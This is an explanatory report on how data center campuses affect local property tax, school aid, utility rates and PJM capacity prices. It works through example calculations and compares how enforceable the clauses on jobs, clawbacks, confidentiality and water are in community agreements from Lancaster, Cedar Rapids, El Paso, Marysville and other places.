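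### How much reaches the schools

Schools usually receive the largest share of property tax, but a new campus may add little to their budgets. In many states, the legislature sets the amount that a school district needs. The state subtracts what the district could raise by taxing its property at a standard rate and pays the rest as aid. When a campus opens, the district has more property to tax, so the state pays less.

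Suppose schools receive 0.6 percentage points of the example's 1% tax rate, and the standard rate in the state's formula is 0.4%. The table shows the effect of the $5 billion of buildings in one year.

| | Schools collect | State aid falls by | Schools' net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | $30 million | $20 million | Gain of $10 million |
| 80% abatement, state counts only the taxed value | $6 million | $4 million | Gain of $2 million |
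| 80% abatement, state counts the full value | $6 million | $20 million | Loss of $14 million |

In the last case, the schools would be better off without the campus. A district can't lose more state aid than it was getting, so a wealthy district that gets little aid keeps most of its new revenue. Before voting on an abatement, a county should ask its state education department which value the formula uses.

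Schools can also lose sales tax revenue. Jacobson (2026), *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*, reports an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Georgia's school districts will give up roughly $300 million this year because of the state's exemption. That includes $3.6 million in Newton County, about $18 million in Cobb County and $35.5 million in Gwinnett County, the state's largest district. The group's analysis also cites the 30% but-for estimate for Georgia, which implies that schools would have received about $210 million of the $300 million without the exemption. The spokesperson for Cobb County's schools said the district had seen no impact from data centers, but this is weak evidence because a district would not notice revenue it never received.

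Property tax could make up the difference in districts that host a campus. Tricia Pridemore, a member of Georgia's Public Service Commission, said that counties south of Atlanta were planning new schools with data center revenue. But Georgia passed a law this year that caps how much local governments and school districts can collect in property tax. If the cap makes no allowance for new construction, a campus would lower other taxpayers' bills, which would still benefit residents, but add nothing to the school budget for the new classrooms they may have expected.

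Even where the money arrives, local officials have to agree on how to divide it. Prince William County's schools were about to lose $31 million promised under a revenue-sharing agreement until the county board voted 5–3 to restore it, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026).

### Depending on one taxpayer

Suppose the example campus opens in a rural county where all the local governments together already collect $100 million a year. Its owner would pay 58% of all local tax in year 1 and 39% in year 5. Total revenue would fall by $75 million between those years, even if the owner kept every promise. A county that hired teachers and deputies based on the first year's revenue would have to lay off many of them.

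A safer rule is to pay for permanent services only from the lowest year's revenue, here $65 million. That leaves $330 million over the ten years for reserves, debt and one-time projects. Loudoun County does something similar. Its chief tax assessor, Robert Wertz, told Marketplace that the county's Revenue Stabilization Fund covers gaps left by mistaken estimates, and that most of the fund will come from data center tax. According to Loudoun Coalition, the county also aims to keep its dependence on that tax from rising, and uses the tax to fund some construction projects instead of borrowing for them.

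Loudoun has many data centers of different ages, which smooths its revenue, but its revenue growth has depended on approving more of them. Data centers supplied 69% of the latest increase in local tax revenue. Residents now object to the noise, power lines and water use, and one retired teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the building. Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* puts the county's 2025 tax base at $170.5 billion. On that base, replacing a tenth of the expected $1.3 billion would mean raising the real property rate by 7.6 cents per $100, or more than 9%.

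Part of the tax base also depends on expected construction. Prince William County had 4,012 acres of vacant data center land in 2025, which it valued at $5.2 billion. At that year's rate, the owners owed about $47 million in tax on it, a fifth of the county's data center real estate revenue. That revenue would shrink if demand for sites collapsed, even if no data centers closed.

An owner can also challenge the assessment. VALTA's *Assessment of Business Personal Property*, a handout on Virginia's rules, describes a 1993 case before the state's Supreme Court. Fairfax County had valued computers using a schedule of set percentages of their original cost, and a company contested its assessment even though the county applied the same schedule to every business in the category. Virginia requires assessments to reflect fair market value, so an owner can contest a schedule whenever used equipment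 sells for less than the schedule implies. If the example campus's owner won a one-quarter cut in the assessed value of its new servers, local governments would lose $22.5 million in the first year. If the case took three years, they would have to refund money they had already spent.

Assessors can also undervalue projects. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that property tax revenue depends on assessing a project at its promised value, and critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of undervaluing its data centers.

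Shorter lives for AI chips could raise or lower revenue, depending on whether the owner replaces them. If the owner replaced all its servers every three years at the same price, the server tax would average $67.5 million a year, because the equipment would never reach the lowest assessment percentages. With a seven-year cycle, it would average $36.4 million. The county could lose revenue if chips quickly became obsolete but stayed in the building, because the owner would have a good case for a lower assessment and the county would have no new purchase to tax. Prince William finds that companies now keep ordinary servers for five to six years, up from three or four, but replace the AI chips inside them more often. It expects this mixture to make equipment harder to classify and value.

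### Reopening the terms after five years

Buildings can also rise in value. Prince William's data centers appreciated by 27% in 2025, compared with about 3% for other commercial property, according to Prince William County (2026). New construction and rising prices raised the value of the county's data center real estate from $2.4 billion in 2021 to $22.1 billion in 2025. A county that had forgiven a percentage of the tax in 2021 would have had the same problem as Saline Township.

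The Federation of American Scientists tried to measure such changes more widely by collecting 2021 to 2026 values for a sample of data center properties in six counties with different markets: Loudoun, King (Washington), Cook (Illinois), Montgomery (Ohio), Maricopa (Arizona) and Fulton (Georgia). Some counties lacked a complete series, and the sample leaves out the tax on equipment. The Federation treats the numbers as early indicators, and they are too limited to support a forecast. It cautiously concludes that governments should not grant exemptions or incentives without a chance to renegotiate after five years, because property values may rise and better technology may reduce the number of jobs.

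Five years is a good term for the example campus because the owner buys new servers then. If the 80% abatement ended after year 5, local governments would collect $490 million over the next five years instead of $98 million. The company would resist, since it plans over 15 to 20 years and would give little weight to a tax break it might lose. The shorter term could therefore make it harder for a county that needs the abatement to win the project. A county that doesn't need it would gain $392 million by not committing to the abatement for years 6 to 10.

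## Working out who pays for the power

The host community keeps the property tax from a data center, but the cost of powering it spreads to everyone on the same utility and regional grid. The example campus would use 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, enough for 365,000 homes using 1,000 kWh a month each. The owner will pay a large electricity bill, but other customers' bills can still rise or fall, depending on how much the utility has to build for the campus and how it sets its rates.

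### How one customer changes everyone's rates

Some of a utility's costs, such as fuel, vary with how much power it sells, while others, such as power plants, lines and substations, are fixed. According to JLARC, utilities recover the cost of new plants and transmission lines, plus a return for their investors, over 20 to 40 years. They sort customers into classes, usually households, small and medium businesses, and large industrial users. A state commission then checks that each class pays roughly what it costs to serve.

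Suppose a utility sells 20 billion kWh a year and has $1 billion a year in fixed costs, or 5 cents per kWh. If it can serve the example campus with its existing plants and lines, the same $1 billion is spread over 24.38 billion kWh, and the fixed cost falls to 4.1 cents per kWh. If the utility has to build for the campus, its fixed costs rise. Under the table's assumptions, customers pay 9.5% of the price of a new investment in the first year. That consists of 2.5% to recover the price over a forty-year life, plus a 7% return.

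| New investment for the campus | Fixed costs in the first year | Fixed cost per kWh | Change in a 1,000 kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 4.1 cents | Down $9 |
| $1.5 billion | $1.14 billion | 4.7 cents | Down $3 |
| $2.3 billion | $1.22 billion | 5.0 cents | None |
| $3 billion | $1.29 billion | 5.3 cents | Up $3 |

The campus lowers other customers' bills if the utility can serve it with less than about $2.3 billion of new investment. That threshold assumes every customer pays the same amount per kWh toward fixed costs. Large customers usually pay less, partly because they connect directly to transmission lines and don't use the neighborhood wires. If the campus paid 3 cents per kWh toward fixed costs instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about $1.4 billion.

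### If the campus leaves early

Suppose the utility builds a $1.5 billion power plant with a forty-year life for the campus, and the company signs a fifteen-year power contract. Customers pay off $37.5 million of the plant's cost each year, so if the campus closes after fifteen years, they have paid off $562.5 million and $937.5 million is still unpaid. This is a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of a plant or line built for a customer who leaves or uses less power than planned. If customers instead repaid the plant in equal yearly installments at 7%, like a mortgage, about $1.3 billion would be left, because the early payments would mostly cover the 7% return.

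In the first year after the closure, the other customers would owe $37.5 million of the plant's cost plus a return of about $66 million. Spread over 20 billion kWh, that would add about $5 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh.

The loss would be smaller if the utility could sell the plant's power to someone else, which would be easy in a region short of power. But the campus is most likely to close when demand for AI computing falls, and other data centers might cut back at the same time. JLARC points out that a few companies account for much of the industry's demand in Virginia, so demand could fall substantially if one of them gave up on AI products.

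Customer-owned electric cooperatives face a more immediate risk. At 6 cents per kWh, the example campus would owe nearly $22 million a month. JLARC warns that a cooperative could go bankrupt if a data center failed to pay a large enough bill, because the other members would have to cover it.

### Have data centers raised bills so far?

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that residential rates fell by about 0.4% for every 10% rise in a state's data center capacity between 2015 and 2024. They attribute the fall mainly to cost spreading, as in the table's first row, and add that new power plants have tended to cost less per kWh than older ones.

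Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states could mislead. Watten and colleagues instead predicted each state's data center growth from the length of interstate highway planned there in 1947. Fiber lines often follow highways and data centers follow fiber, but today's power prices had no influence on the 1947 plan. The researchers then compared residential power prices in states with more and less predicted growth, adjusting for population and economic output.

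Their other results are much closer to zero. The highway plan never changes, so they could not use it to compare a state with its own past. When they made that comparison without it, the fall in rates was less than a tenth as large, and they found no effect when they used year-to-year changes. Highway mileage may also reflect a state's size and terrain, which affect the cost of its power lines. They say that data centers cut the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but their estimate for those years alone is half as strong, which would make the cut about 3%. There is fairly good evidence that data centers did not raise the average state's rates before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

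Yue and Zeng, whose job estimates appear above, found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center began operating. They could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they say the result is less certain than their others. A small utility has fewer sales to spread the cost of a new substation or line over, so the increase is probably smaller for customers of a large utility such as Dominion Energy, which serves much of Virginia.

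Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices rose between 1995 and 2020 in counties where they predicted more data center growth. They estimate an effect of 0.009 when data center revenue grows to about 2.7 times its earlier level. They describe this as an approximate percentage change, which would be 0.9%, but the units look wrong. On that reading, the average county's price would have risen by only 3.8% in 25 years, while the national average rose by more than half, from about 7 to 10.6 cents per kWh. They transformed prices with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but hardly changes small ones, such as a price of 0.07 dollars. The estimate is therefore probably in dollars, which would make the effect 0.9 cents per kWh, or about 8%.

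When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 0.001 and lost statistical significance. The original result may therefore reflect states that have both expensive power and many college graduates, one of their predictors of data center growth. Alternatively, utilities may spread the cost so widely within a state that comparing its counties would miss it. A later version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper, which uses a different design, still finds price increases, but they emerge later.

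The results conflict less than they seem to, because the EPRI study measures whole states, while Yue and Zeng's price result covers only places with small utilities. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities, which profit from building more and selling more power. The other two teams are at universities. The EPRI study's conclusion suits the institute's members, but Watten and Blanford report their weaker results openly and warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are scarce, and tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, so new supply may now cost more than existing supply.

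The EPRI data end in 2024 and the data from Alvarez and colleagues end in 2020, before a sharp rise in the price of generating capacity reached customers in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of the evidence by the consultancy E3, finds little sign that growing demand has raised rates in general, but it notes that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found an exception in that region.

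### What Virginia's rates cover

JLARC commissioned E3 to check whether Virginia's data centers were paying the costs they caused. E3 recalculated how Dominion should divide its costs among customer classes, and its results closely matched the utility's own. The largest gap was in transmission. Dominion assigned 16% of those costs to the class that includes most data centers and 55% to households, while E3 assigned them 18% and 53%. JLARC concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their full cost of service.

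That finding applies to the system as it stood, but JLARC estimated that by 2040 data center growth would add $14 to $37 a month, in 2024 dollars, to a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission charges, which were about $90 when it made the estimate. The lower figure assumes that Virginia builds enough to meet only half the demand it expects. Data centers would pay a large part of the cost of new plants and lines, but the utility would recover the rest from other customer classes over several decades. Scarce supply would also raise the price of energy for everyone.

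A host county can gain even if these estimates are right. In a county with 20,000 homes, households would together pay at most $8.9 million a year more for power because of the whole industry's growth in Virginia. The example campus alone would owe an average of $98 million a year in ordinary property tax. Households in neighboring counties on the same utility would pay the same increase without getting any of the tax.

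### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM runs the grid in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. It holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power plants offer to be available in a given year, and it buys enough capacity to meet its forecast of peak demand. It generally pays one price for all the capacity it buys. If new data centers push that price up, households pay more even if their own use hasn't changed and their utility has built nothing.

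PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has been above $320 in the three auctions since, and only a temporary cap kept it from going higher. If a utility buys all its capacity at auction, a home that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand would pay about $20 a month at the latest price of $325, up from about $2 at $28.92. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that in Ohio's data center corridor, AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data centers.

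PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much of the cost comes from data centers by calculating what the auction would have cost without them. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, and $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost of the last four. These sums include what the data centers themselves will pay. The forecast for the latest auction included 21,470 MW of data center demand, which would cost about $2.5 billion at $325 per MW-day. Other customers would therefore pay about $3.8 billion more because of data centers.

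Divided evenly, that comes to about $87 million a year for every 500 MW of data centers, nearly as much as the example campus's total property tax. This average is only a rough guide to the effect of one more campus. The money goes to the owners of power plants, some of whom may respond by building more, and utilities that own their plants return some of it to customers. Still, a project can pay its own bill in full and benefit its host county while costing the region about as much as the county gains.

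Much of the cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the one before the latest, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers was for unbuilt sites, the trade news outlet Utility Dive reported. In the latest auction, existing sites accounted for about 5,000 MW of the 21,470 MW. If none of the others opened, the remaining customers would pay about $5.7 billion of the $6.3 billion, less anything PJM recovered by reselling the surplus.

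Such forecasts can change quickly. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to fill the shortfall left by one of its auctions. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, the purchase could be as small as 630 MW by November 2026 because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers.

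The auction prices are already reaching customers. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale power price from January through July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. That is about 1 cent per kWh, or $10 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh if its utility passes on the full amount. The figure excludes any effect data centers have on energy or transmission prices.

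Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that the main cause of higher bills is the design of PJM's auction rather than data centers. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the data center industry. Both explanations may be partly right, because if PJM's model makes supply look scarcer than it is, each new data center will raise the price by more.

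### Minimum payments, exit fees and collateral

A large-load tariff is a utility's special set of rates and contract terms for very large customers. One of the best known, in Ohio, requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less, according to Faivre and Cen. The state's utility commission also requires companies to show they can pay, and to pay an exit fee if they cancel. These terms discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build, which should also improve the utility's forecasts.

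The Ohio tariff mainly protects AEP Ohio's spending on wires, because customers can buy power from competing suppliers. It does not address PJM's capacity price. Its twelve-year term is also short compared with the life of the equipment. If the same terms applied to the $1.5 billion plant and the example campus never opened, the company would pay $382.5 million of the plant's cost over twelve years, leaving more than $1.1 billion unpaid.

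An exit fee covers a customer who leaves before the contract ends. For the example plant, it would have to start near $1.5 billion and fall by $37.5 million a year. But a company that leaves when its fifteen-year contract ends owes no fee, and $937.5 million of the plant's cost is still unrecovered. To avoid this, the utility could charge the campus for the whole plant over fifteen years, or $100 million a year instead of $37.5 million. That would add about 1.4 cents per kWh to the campus's price before the utility's return. A company that expects to stay for decades might accept the higher price if it fell after year 15. If the company refused, the commission would learn something about its plans.

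The company that signs a power contract may be a small affiliate with no other assets, so the utility might not be able to collect an exit fee unless it has a guarantee from the parent company or collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee. A bank guarantee for the full $937.5 million would cost the company about $9 million a year if the bank charged 1%. Utilities may accept less collateral from a company with a strong credit rating, which saves the company money but leaves customers exposed if its finances get worse over fifteen years.

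A customer can also stop buying power from its utility without closing. Virginia lets large customers buy from other suppliers, and JLARC warns that if enough data centers did so, generation costs could shift to the utility's remaining customers. A minimum payment protects those customers only if it still applies after a data center changes suppliers.

### Separate rate classes and special contracts

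Dominion has billed data centers in the same rate class as factories and other large customers. A separate class lets regulators measure what it costs to serve data centers as a group and set their rates accordingly. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved one in November 2025 for customers of 25 MW or more, to start in January 2027. These customers will have to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

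JLARC had warned that a separate class would not be enough. The commission also has to decide how much of each new power plant and power line the class should pay for, and an old formula could still assign much of the cost to households. Dominion's rates change only every one or two years, so they can lag behind fast growth. A rate class also can't protect customers from higher market prices. If Virginia slowed its data center growth, companies might build elsewhere in PJM, which would still raise prices in Virginia.

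Some utilities instead negotiate a special contract with one customer. Researchers at Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative have argued that state commissions often approve these contracts with key terms kept confidential, so outsiders can't check whether other customers are covering part of the cost. A discount of 1 cent per kWh would save the example campus $43.8 million a year. If the discounted price were below the cost of serving the campus, the utility could try to recover the difference from its other customers in its next rate review.

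A company may have good reason to hide how its power use varies from hour to hour, but it doesn't have good reason to hide the contract's length, minimum payment, exit fee and collateral, which determine most of the risk to other customers. A special contract can also be stricter than a standard tariff, since the utility can base the terms on the particular power plant or line it has to build. A county can't set these terms, but it can ask the commission to publish them, and it can wait to vote on a tax break until it has seen them.

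### Companies that bring their own power

A company can also pay for a new power plant itself, at the campus or elsewhere on the grid. This removes most of the stranded-cost problem for generation, because the plant's owner bears the loss if the campus closes. PJM's market monitor recommends that all new data centers do this. The monitor expects such a rule to limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers, but expects the effect of existing data centers to remain, according to the American Public Power Association.

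The plant has to be new, because a company that contracts with an existing plant takes supply away from everyone else. The plant also has to start running at about the same time as the campus. A long wait for turbines could leave the campus drawing on the grid for years, and other customers would pay higher prices in the meantime. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) finds that new generating capacity tends to appear about three years after a county's first data center, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no increase. It also finds that data centers in the Northeast are associated with less new capacity.

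Even a data center campus with its own power plant will usually need the grid when the plant breaks down or closes for maintenance. Someone has to pay for the lines and spare capacity kept ready for those hours. If the company is billed only for the energy it takes from the grid, it will pay very little toward them, so the contract should charge for the capacity it reserves.

### The pledge to protect ratepayers

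On March 4, 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed what the White House called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs, according to Utility Dive. Microsoft had said in January that it would pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had said in February that it would cover price increases that its data centers cause for consumers.

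A company can fairly easily keep its promise to pay for a substation or a line that serves only its campus, and it can accept a tariff that charges it for a new plant. Covering the rise in the market price is much harder, because a company that pays its own bill in full still makes capacity more expensive for everyone else. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, told Utility Dive that companies can't meet the pledge under PJM's current rules. To offset the price increase, by the average above, the owner of a 500 MW campus would have to pay other customers about $87 million a year on top of its own bill, and PJM has no system for collecting and distributing that money.

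Bowring proposes that PJM take data centers out of the main auction. Those that can't bring their own generation would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. They would pay the price that their own demand creates, and other customers would not pay for data centers that never open. But these contracts are the same length as the one in the stranded-plant example, so whoever builds a 40-year plant would have to recover most of the cost within 15 years or bet on later sales.

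A community shouldn't count the pledge as part of what it gets from a deal unless the same promise appears in a tariff or a signed contract. Only the utility commission or PJM can deal with most of the cost. But the pledge can help a county or consumer advocate ask a company to support a stricter tariff, because a company that has promised to protect ratepayers will find it awkward to oppose one before the state commission.

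### Federal rules on large connections

States regulate retail electricity sales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. A large campus involves both, because it is a retail customer that connects to the transmission grid. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW. Energy Central, an industry site, reported in April 2026 that the rulemaking was continuing. FERC had also told the grid operator PJM to redo its framework for data centers that locate beside power plants. Later in the year, Hong's *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap for Third Straight Year* named FERC's show-cause orders, which require a grid operator or company to justify its existing rules or change them, as a risk for investors in the region.

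In July 2026 PJM's board proposed a "backstop" auction to buy the missing capacity, along with plans for curtailing data centers (cutting their supply when the grid runs short). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners think FERC's response will probably influence who bears the costs and risks, according to *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026). Curtailment could save customers a lot of money. If the example campus agreed to shut down or switch to its own generators during the few hours of highest demand, PJM would not have to buy capacity for it. The company would lose some computing in those hours, and the neighbors would face the generators' noise and exhaust.

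Someone must also pay for the backstop. Joint Consumer Advocates, which represents customers before PJM, objected in comments on an earlier plan that a utility with no data centers could end up paying for capacity that data centers need. The group wants PJM to exclude new data centers from its future main auctions and to base the size of the backstop on what buyers request directly.

In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the main auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten the grid's reliability.

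## Writing terms on money, jobs, energy and water that can be enforced

A county can't set the power tariff, but it writes its own contract with the company. The Federation of American Scientists counted how many of the ten contracts it collected address each issue.

| Matter | Contracts that address it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Compliance with existing law | 10 |
| Taxes; transparency; remedies; transfer to another company | 9 each |
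| Public improvements; payments to the community | 8 each |
| Employment | 7 |
| Energy; water; mortgages and foreclosure | 6 each |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting; forced purchase of land | 3 each |
| Electronic waste | 2 |

The counts overstate what companies have promised, because they include any mention of a topic. El Paso is one of the six counted under energy. The energy clause in the City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement* with Wurldwide LLC, a Meta company, states that the company is exploring solar, geothermal and wind power but "shall not be obligated to pursue" them. Pima County, Arizona, is one of the eight counted under payments, although its figures are projected payments that the developer can choose not to make.

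An enforceable promise has a number and a date, so both sides can tell when the company has broken it. A duty to report and a right to inspect let the government check whether the company has kept it. A penalty gives the company a reason to comply, and security, such as a bank guarantee, ensures there is money to pay the penalty. The contract also needs to say what happens if the property is sold, or the promise may end with the sale. The Federation found that the environmental terms in particular were often broad or optional, with few means of enforcing them.

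### Four contracts compared

| | What the public gives | What the company promises | If the company falls short | If the property changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | No city tax break | $20 million; a daily water limit | City draws on a letter of credit, or asks a court to enforce other terms | New owner must take on the obligations |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 70% tax rebate for 20 years per phase | Up to $18 million; 15 jobs per phase | City can suspend or end the deal, or sue, after 60 days | City must consent, with exceptions such as affiliates |
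| El Paso, Texas | 80% of city property tax for 15 years per phase, after an abatement | $800 million investment and 50 jobs, as conditions | City pays less or ends the deal | Company can transfer to affiliates, buyers and tenants on notice |
| Marysville, Ohio | Full exemption for 15 years per building | About $1.2 million a year, plus adjustments | Company repays up to three years' tax if the site closes | Company can transfer to affiliates and buyers, and notice releases it |

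Lancaster's contract is strongest on money. The November 2025 draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) requires the owners to give the city a $20 million letter of credit by the time they first draw on a construction loan. The city may instead accept a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. A letter of credit is a bank's commitment to pay when the city presents the agreed documents, so the city can collect without suing, even if the owners are bankrupt. In exchange, the letter is the city's only remedy for a missed payment.

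The $20 million depends on construction. Each of the two buildings on the eastern campus triggers $10 million in payments, half when its loan begins paying out and half when it opens. If the second building never gets a loan, its owner owes nothing. The third building, on the western campus, would hold about half of the project's two million square feet, but it triggers no scheduled payment to either fund.

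After the Cedar Rapids council approved a larger project, the estimated rebate to the developer, QTS, rose from $529 million to as much as $1 billion, but QTS's payments to a community fund stayed capped at $18 million, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow*. The capped amount fell from 3.4% of the rebate to as little as 1.8%. QTS pays up to $6 million for each phase, so three phases could reach the cap. The Gazette reports that there may be seven, and the last four would then earn rebates without adding to the fund. If the contract had set the payment at 5% of each year's rebate, the fund could have reached $50 million.

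The length of El Paso's tax break is easy to misread. The City of El Paso's *Data Centers*, a web page for residents, describes a 15-year period for the first phase that includes ten years of abatement. The contract puts the fifteen annual grants after the ten years of abatement, so city tax on one phase can be reduced for 25 years. The city values the combined city and county tax relief at about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all five. Good Jobs First values the package at $687.6 million, or about $13.8 million for each of the 50 jobs.

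The company can end the El Paso contract at any time and for any reason, but the city can end it only if the company breaks its terms. In April 2026, the council was told in a briefing that ending the agreements without cause could cost more than $1 billion, according to the City of El Paso (2026). Most of the council members who heard this had not been in office when the city signed.

### Whether any of the job terms bind

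The Federation concludes that none of the ten contracts has binding job requirements, only projections. Yet it also describes penalties for missing job targets in El Paso and in Warrenton, Missouri. The El Paso contract explains most of the contradiction. One sentence commits the company to at least 50 full-time jobs, and another adds that nothing in the contract requires the company to reach that number. The jobs are a condition of the full grant, so the city can pay the company less if it misses the target but can't sue.

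Each missing job takes eight percentage points off the 80% grant, so a company with 45 jobs gets 40%, and a company with 40 or fewer gets nothing that year. If the example campus paid its $50 million of property tax to one city and got $40 million back on these terms, each missing job would cost the owner $4 million a year. That is about forty times a $100,000 salary, so the owner would save money by filling the post.

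The job target is low. It requires fifty jobs, a third of the example campus's staff. The jobs need to pay only the area's median wage, with a floor of $16.43 an hour, and remote workers count if they live in the county or within 50 miles of the site. The deadline is 11 years after vertical construction begins, four years after the first buildings must be finished. After that, the condition lasts as long as the grants do, but the contract requires only one employment report.

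The Federation describes a stricter term in Warrenton. The developer must create and maintain 35 jobs in each of two phases, with average pay of $100,000 or more, within five years of occupancy. If it fails, it must make additional payments in lieu of taxes. St. Louis plans to charge fixed damages if the developer hires fewer people than agreed, though parts of that deal may still be under negotiation. Marysville's figure of about 50 jobs is expressly a good-faith estimate.

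The Federation's conclusion is therefore right about Marysville and technically right about El Paso, but too sweeping for all ten, since at least three of the contracts tie money to a number of jobs. A negotiator should copy El Paso's sliding scale, raise the required number of jobs close to the number the company says it will have, and require an annual payroll report.

### Getting money back

A condition works only while the government still has something to withhold. The example campus would get its first sales-tax saving before anyone could count its permanent staff. If it cut staff in year 3, the state would have no exemption to withhold until the owner bought new servers in year 6. A tax break that comes early needs a clawback, a term that makes the company repay benefits if it misses its commitments.

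El Paso's contract has a repayment clause, but it covers only one offense. If a court convicts the company of a pattern of employing unauthorized workers, the company must repay every grant within 120 days, with 4% simple interest. Texas law requires that term. For any other breach, the company keeps what it has received. Extending the clause to more breaches would have protected the city much better.

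If the data center stops operating for more than a year, Marysville's clawback lets the city recover up to all of the forgiven tax for the year of closure and the two years before it. If the example campus had a full exemption on its buildings and closed in year 10, the city could recover up to $150 million of the $500 million forgiven by then. A proportional clawback, under which the company repays forgiven tax in proportion to the share of the fifteen-year term it did not complete, would return $167 million. Marysville's formula is simpler and could recover nearly as much in this example, but it has no effect on a company that keeps a nearly empty building running.

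A lien, which is a claim on the property itself, also secures the clawback. If the owner is a shell company with no other assets, or sells the site, the city can still collect from the value of the land and buildings. How much it collects depends on who gets paid first. If a lender with an earlier mortgage is owed $4 billion and the empty campus sells for $3 billion, a city behind that lender gets nothing. Frederick County, Maryland, dealt with this by requiring lenders with the power to sell the property to put their claims behind the county's.

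St. Louis will require a data center developer to make up part of any shortfall in forecast tax revenue. From 2029, according to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*, the city will compare the taxes it collects from the data center with the yearly projections in the agreement, and the developer will pay $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. At the example campus, delaying the year 6 server replacement would cut that year's tax by $82.5 million, and the developer would pay $12.4 million under this formula. That is only 15% of the loss, but it gives the developer a reason not to exaggerate the forecast.

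### How promises lose their force

Confidentiality terms can prevent a government from learning about a breach. El Paso may send two employees to inspect the site at most once a year, with 30 days' notice and an escort. The company can make them sign a confidentiality agreement and leave behind any documents they see. The city can inspect only in calendar years when the company files a report, and the contract requires two reports, one on completion and one on employment. Unless the company files others for later phases, the city can inspect in only two of the contract's 35 years. The city must also oppose requests for the company's confidential business information, even if the company has not specifically designated it as confidential.

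Some confidentiality is reasonable. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argues that efficient cooling and electricity use give companies a competitive advantage. But a town can check compliance with a water limit using daily totals in gallons, which reveal little about how the cooling works. The contract should list the figures that will always be public and let the company ask to keep the rest confidential.

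If a company can transfer its obligations without the government's consent, they can end up with a company that can't meet them. In El Paso, the company can transfer them to an affiliate, a future owner or a tenant by giving notice, and is then free of whatever it transferred. DeKalb, Illinois, also allows transfers to affiliates and successors without consent. The World Resources Institute recommends that the parent company also sign the contract, so that dissolving the local company doesn't end the obligations. Frederick County requires its written approval for a transfer, which it can't unreasonably withhold, and records the obligations against the land so that they bind every later owner. Cedar Rapids has a useful rule that bars a later owner from using the site as tax-exempt property.

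Contracts also often waive damages for indirect losses. If a county borrows to build a school because a company promised a campus, the interest on that debt might be such a loss. El Paso and the company both gave up these claims, except for gross negligence, bad faith or willful misconduct. Festus, Missouri, has a similar waiver. Pima County also can't ask a court to make the developer keep its promises, and disputes about the developer's renewable energy commitment go to nonbinding mediation. Since a waiver can protect the government too, a small city may be unwise to remove it. Fixing the damages in advance, as St. Louis did, gives the city a definite sum without exposing it to an unlimited claim.

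### Rewriting a water clause

In Lancaster's one-sentence water clause, the owners agree that "their use of municipal water" will not exceed 20,000 gallons a day at either campus. This limit is demanding, since the site's previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. A developer in Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, signed a deal for up to 400,000 gallons a day, according to Common Dreams' *Data Center Giant Secures $14 Million Deal*. The township also drew up a community benefits agreement with the same developer for its 694-acre site, according to Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

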